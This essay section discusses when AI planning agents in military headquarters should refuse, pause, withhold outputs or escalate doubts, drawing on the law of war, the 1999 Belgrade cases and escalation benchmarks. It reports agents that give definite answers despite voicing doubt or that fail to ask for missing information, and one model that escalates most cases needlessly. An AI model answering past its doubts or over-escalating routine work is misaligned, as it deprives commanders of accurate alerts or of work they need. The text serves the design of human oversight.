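An agent can respond to a doubt about its task in five ways. It can refuse the whole task. It can pause and keep its place so that it can resume after a person decides. It can withhold one output and finish the others. It can continue only as an adviser, proposing actions but not taking them. Or it can carry on and attach a warning, but this is not a stop, because the action goes ahead whether or not anybody reads the warning.

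The right response depends mainly on what is in doubt.

| Doubt about | Example | Usual response | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A building's record is seven years old | Withhold the output that relies on the record | An analyst who can open the source |
| Scope | The only open road runs outside the division's area | Pause the movement and propose the road | The officer who set the agent's limits |
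| Authority | The trucks belong to another division | Continue only as an adviser | The other division's commander, or the headquarters above both |
| Lawfulness | A target may be a clinic | Pause the attack, or refuse if it is plainly unlawful | The commander, with legal advice |

A warning is enough when the output is advisory and a mistake would do little harm, as with a travel time based on yesterday's traffic. With a tasking output, trucks may have already left by the time people read the warning.

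An agent that withholds an output has to show that something is missing. If it silently drops a building from a target list, a reviewer can't tell that building from one the agent never found. Refusal should be rare, because an agent that refuses a whole resupply task over one doubtful warehouse leaves the guns without shells. An agent can also be wrong about the law, so if it is merely unsure, it should pause and let people decide.

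The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and software agents share work, has the agent name a category when it abstains, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or an authority boundary. A headquarters could use these categories to send doubts about evidence to an analyst and doubts about authority to a commander, provided the agent picks the right category.

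### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, forces must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, notes that what the rules on precautions mean in practice remains controversial in many cases.

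Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads this duty as binding everyone involved in an attack, including the people who carry it out. He was a legal adviser at the ICRC but wrote in his own name. He gives the example of an aircrew with orders to destroy a command centre who see a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation, and they may not bomb unless they receive it.

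The duty to stop can apply even after a weapon has left the aircraft. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a pilot who had already fired at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

An agent has no legal duties, but it may be the first part of a headquarters to receive the decisive fact. Suppose that at 03:00 it processes a report that families are sheltering in a target building, then files the report without alerting anyone. The headquarters' records now show the danger, but nobody who could cancel the strike knows about it. It is uncertain whether the law would treat the danger as "apparent" in that case, and a commander should avoid that risk. The agent should suspend any step it controls and alert someone who can stop the remaining steps.

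The agent should report new facts and leave the commander to judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive, because an agent that handles one target among hundreds has a narrow view of the operation. Quéguiner accepts that one pilot can seldom judge this for a large operation either, since destroying a single bridge may be worth little unless the other bridges fall too. But he does not accept that the pilot may therefore simply trust the planners. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians take cover under the bridge must at least hold fire until they leave or until a superior confirms the order in light of the new facts. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, similarly says that forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm when the situation on the ground has changed.

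### Belgrade, 1999

Two cases from NATO's 1999 campaign show how much depends on who has the doubt. In the first, on 14 April, planners began to wonder whether a convoy they had been attacking was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. According to Quéguiner, they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner adds that the planners might still be liable for not having doubted sooner.

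On the night of 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The US government told Beijing that June that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. By its account, an intelligence officer had estimated the agency's position from the street numbers on nearby roads and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake did not contain the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there in 1996. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

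According to the American account, another intelligence officer suspected before the strike that the building was not the agency's headquarters, though he did not know it was an embassy. He told working-level colleagues, including some at the headquarters in Europe that was preparing the strikes, but his doubt never reached anyone who both understood it and had the power to remove the target.

This officer could warn people but had no power to pause the strike, and the building stayed on the list while he tried to persuade them. If unresolved doubt about a target's identity had automatically suspended the strike, the delay would have done little harm, since an office building would still have been there the following week. An agent in the same position would need two things the officer lacked: a recipient with the authority to decide, and a block on the target until that person does.

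### The stop clause for weapons

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, suppose a drone has until 14:00 to attack a launcher inside a ten-kilometre box. If the launcher leaves the box at 13:58, the drone must break off or get further input from its operator. If the operator does not reply, the drone may not continue.

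The clause does not legally bind planning agents, since the Directive excludes systems that are not weapons. With some changes, it is still a sensible design rule for them. A weapon can measure its position and the time, but an agent may not detect that it has drifted from the purpose of its task. Braga and colleagues' design for Brazil's forces would therefore check continuously whether the agent's actions still serve the authorised objective and flag any drift for human review.

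Stopping a planning task halfway can also do more harm than breaking off an engagement. An aborted missile strike usually leaves the target as it was. But if an agent is rerouting six convoys away from a destroyed bridge and stops after three, the other three keep driving towards it. The headquarters has to define a safe stopping point for each task in advance, which for the convoys might be holding all six at the next covered halt.

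The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to planning software. One of them is that people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This lets a person stop an agent but does not require the agent to stop by itself, so it is of little use when nobody is watching the agent.

### A published escalation rule

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a general rule that an agent should hand a decision to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the task has exceeded its budget. In military planning, the rule would apply to an order to blow up a bridge or a routing task that had used too much fuel.

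The rule would miss both main problems in the invented example. Adding the warehouse to a strike list is easy and reversible, and the agent may be quite confident about a seven-year-old record. A 20-minute hold on the neighbouring division's trucks also uses none of the agent's own budget and expires automatically. A military version of the rule therefore needs two more triggers: data past its maximum age, and any action that commits someone else's resources.

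*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) has the agent escalate when a rule forbids the action outright, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is unsure whether it is allowed. These triggers would probably cover the borrowed trucks. In a supermarket supply chain, the agent stopped before placing a $45,000 order because the rules required a manager's approval above $10,000. The paper illustrates the method with only four scenarios of its own, which show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

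Bandara and colleagues argue that agents comply better when they reason about rules than when outside software enforces them. This is unconvincing for the $10,000 limit, because comparing two numbers needs no reasoning and, as they concede, a language model can reach different conclusions about the same case on different runs. Ordinary software should check budgets, dates and ownership, and the model should raise doubts that no fixed rule covers. Wei and Shu likewise want escalation triggers in software that the state controls, not only in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety settings. Otherwise, a routine model update could change when the agent stops.

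### The cost of waiting

Stopping also causes delay, and shells that arrive late may be much less useful. A simple model weighs this loss against the harm a check could prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the harm of acting wrongly, *B* the benefit of acting rightly, and *k* the share of that benefit that remains after the delay.

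If the agent acts at once, the expected result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. If it stops for a check, a correct action still goes ahead but yields only *kB*, and a wrong action does harm only when the check misses the error. The expected result is then (1 − *p*)*kB* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should stop if

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*B*.

The left side is the expected harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to the delay. Suppose a check finds 80 per cent of errors, a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 100, *B* = 10), and 70 per cent of the benefit survives the delay. The agent should then stop when *p* exceeds 3 ÷ 83, or about 3.6 per cent. In the table, only one value changes at a time.

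| Change from the example | Stop when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 per cent |
| A hurried check finds only 20 per cent of errors | 13 per cent |
| The delay destroys the whole benefit | 11 per cent |
| A wrong action does only as much harm as a right one does good | 27 per cent |
| The delay costs nothing | 0 |

The agent should stop if there is more than about a one-in-nine chance that the action is wrong, even when waiting would destroy the entire benefit. The threshold is considerably higher when the reviewer is poor at catching errors, because waiting achieves little if the reviewer will probably approve the error.

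The model assumes that the check never rejects a correct action and that waiting does no harm beyond the lost benefit, and it doesn't count the reviewer's time. If each check takes reviewer time valued at 1 unit, the threshold rises from 3.6 to 4.8 per cent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) counts the reviewer's time but leaves out delay. It assumes that a person always resolves the case correctly, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75 per cent sure.

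An agent has many chances to ask for help during a long task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed and hands over when that becomes the better choice. An agent that can open one more report in ten seconds may do well to read it before interrupting anyone. But the method depends on accurate estimates, and in the paper's simulations it failed when the agent's confidence was badly calibrated.

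### Why legal duties are different

The formula is suitable only for actions that are lawful and within the agent's scope. If the benefit in the example were 10,000 instead of 10, the agent would act unless the chance of error exceeded 97 per cent. Applied to a strike, the formula would permit an attack on a building that was almost certainly a school if the enemy commander who might be inside was important enough.

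Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is not military, however much they would have gained had it been military. The law weighs military advantage against civilian harm only when the target is military. Authority works in a similar way, because badly needing the neighbouring division's trucks does not give the commander authority to use them.

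The difficult cases are those where nothing is yet apparent but some doubt remains. No check rules out error, so every force tolerates some doubt in practice. Lawyers disagree about how much is acceptable and whether it may vary with the stakes. Quéguiner holds that a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military, and that bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. An agent that accepted more doubt for a more valuable target would be making a legal judgement that belongs to the commander.

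### Whether models know when to stop

A rule that an agent must stop when it is unsure works only if the agent is unsure at the right times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, along with others that do. Some questions lacked an essential detail, such as the weight of a dog that needed medicine. Others rested on a false premise or asked about facts that had changed since the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the information needed to solve them.

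The models often answered when they should have abstained. Within the Llama family, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the versions without it. They sometimes expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human markers 88 per cent of the time.

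The questions about changed facts are also less relevant to military planning than they look, because they test what a model learned in training. A model could do well on them and still rely on a seven-year-old database entry that it reads while working as an agent.

The tests in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models detect when a problem cannot be solved, even when they go on to answer it. This is somewhat encouraging, because if models already detect such problems, part of the remedy is to get them to act on that detection.

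Newer tests give agents longer tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) took coding and database tasks and removed information, or made it ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask a simulated person for what was missing. They solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to judge when to ask. They had the skill to finish the tasks and a way to ask, so they failed mostly because they did not notice what they needed to ask. Training one mid-sized model to ask better questions improved its judgement, which suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

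*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents that use tools halt before they start a task or partway through it. A headquarters needs agents that can do both. For example, an agent may have good reason to start a resupply task at 06:00 and to stop it at 06:20, when a report arrives that the road is mined.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how reliable evidence had to be before a model would act on its own prediction instead of passing the case to a person. They gave eight models recorded human decisions to predict, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and told each model how reliable the evidence was. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the evidence was about 53 per cent reliable, barely better than chance. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so only at 91 per cent.

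The models also misjudged their own accuracy, overestimating it in 66 per cent of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, behaving as if it were right 80 per cent of the time when it was right 78 per cent of the time. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some cases about abusive comments. A test that reports only the average could therefore miss that an agent is reliable on questions about fuel but badly overconfident on questions about buildings.

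GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65 to 87 per cent when researchers told the models that an error counted four times as much as a question and let them reason at length. Special training brought another model close to 100 per cent, even on a subject it had not trained on. But that model was reading its chance of success from the prompt, and it scored about 84 per cent when the researchers removed the figure. A planning agent rarely receives such a figure, so the near-perfect result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an old target record.

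None of these tests involved military planning, but the large differences between models matter to a headquarters because replacing one model with another could change how often its agent stops, even if the rules stay the same.

### Too many alerts

An agent that stops constantly has also failed. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, the fitted results for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it would escalate more than half of its cases even if the evidence were perfectly reliable. A staff using such an agent would do nearly all of the work itself and also have to read the agent's messages.

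Even a well-designed rule produces many false alarms when errors do serious harm. In the example, a 3.6 per cent chance of being wrong is just enough to justify stopping an action, but about 27 in every 28 actions at that threshold will turn out to be fine. Officers who see a week of false alarms may start approving without looking. If that cuts the share of errors they catch from 80 to 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 13 per cent, and many of the alerts are no longer worth sending. CNN's account of the Minab strike, in which commanders approved targets despite warnings about old records, would be an extreme case of people no longer heeding alerts.

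A headquarters can reduce the number of alerts without ignoring real doubts. If one closed bridge affects forty trucks, the agent should send one message. Questions that can wait until noon can go on a list. *CHAP* treats the rate of abstentions as a signal, since a high rate may indicate missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. If half of an agent's stops concern old building records, the staff should update the records before changing the threshold for stopping. They should not raise the threshold for doubts about whether a target is lawful, even if those alerts are the most tiresome.

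### The escalation message

The agents described by Bandara and colleagues send a message giving the intended action, the rule that triggered the stop and the agent's reasoning. A commander also needs to know how old the information is, what the alternatives are and how long there is to decide. For the warehouse in the invented example, a complete message might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
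|---|---|
| Intended action | Put the warehouse forward as a target for this evening |
| Doubt | Nothing since the last check shows that the army still uses it |
| Age of data | Use last confirmed seven years ago |
| Options | Drop the target, search for recent evidence, or request a drone flight |
| Deadline | 16:00; without a decision, the warehouse comes off this evening's list |

The agent must state its doubt specifically enough for an officer or analyst to check, as in "no evidence of use for seven years" rather than "confidence 0.71." The deadline should be the moment when a decision stops being useful, and the message should state what will happen at that point. If an agent marks everything urgent, people will soon stop believing it.

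The agent should send its message to the lowest-ranking person who can settle the doubt, with a copy to whoever will decide on the action. For the warehouse, it asks the analyst for evidence and tells the commander that the target is on hold. The agent also has to tell anyone waiting for the action it stopped. If it pauses a convoy, the gunners at the other end need to know that their shells will be late.

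Some designs let an agent escalate to other software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows the recipient to be a person, an agent with more authority or an automated workflow, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* has a weaker model hand over to a stronger one. The stronger model can settle a factual doubt, such as how to read a smudged delivery note, but it has no more release authority than the weaker one and so cannot settle a doubt about authority.

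### If nobody answers

In the *Five-Plane* architecture, an agent suspends its work when it escalates and resumes only when the recipient responds. *CHAP* also allows a lighter kind of question, with a default answer if nobody replies in time. Its example is a support agent whose customer has two orders and mentions cancelling only one. A default is harmless for advisory work, such as choosing a map scale. For a tasking output, the default must be that the action does not start. Otherwise, the agent would release its own action when nobody replied. If the action is already under way, the agent should go to the safe stopping point. The only exception is an action that a standing authorisation already covers.

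An enemy could exploit this rule by jamming a headquarters' radios or feeding it contradictory reports, bringing every agent to a halt. Wei and Shu acknowledge that a system which always shuts down when something fails is safer than one that carries on, but they call it strategically brittle if nothing can take its place. They propose planning substitutes and reduced modes of working beforehand. For a planning staff, these could include a named deputy for every decision, a few narrow standing authorisations and officers who can still route a convoy by hand.

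In the invented example, most work can continue even though nobody can reach the commander between 06:00 and 06:40. The agent keeps drafting orders for the three options, sends the question about the warehouse to an analyst and passes the proposal to borrow trucks to the operations officer, who can telephone the neighbouring division. Trucks from the commander's own division can also leave if the commander has delegated release authority for resupply.

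Anything else should wait. If the benefit shrinks evenly over the task's 24-hour limit, a 40-minute delay reduces it by about 3 per cent. With the other values from the example, the agent should stop whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.35 per cent, so it should stop for nearly any real doubt.

If the commander still cannot be reached at 06:40, the request goes to the second-in-command or the next headquarters up, with the same message and an updated deadline. If the radios fail completely, the officers present may have to act on their own judgement within the commander's intent. The agent may not act on its own judgement, but it keeps the three draft orders current for whichever officer makes the decision.
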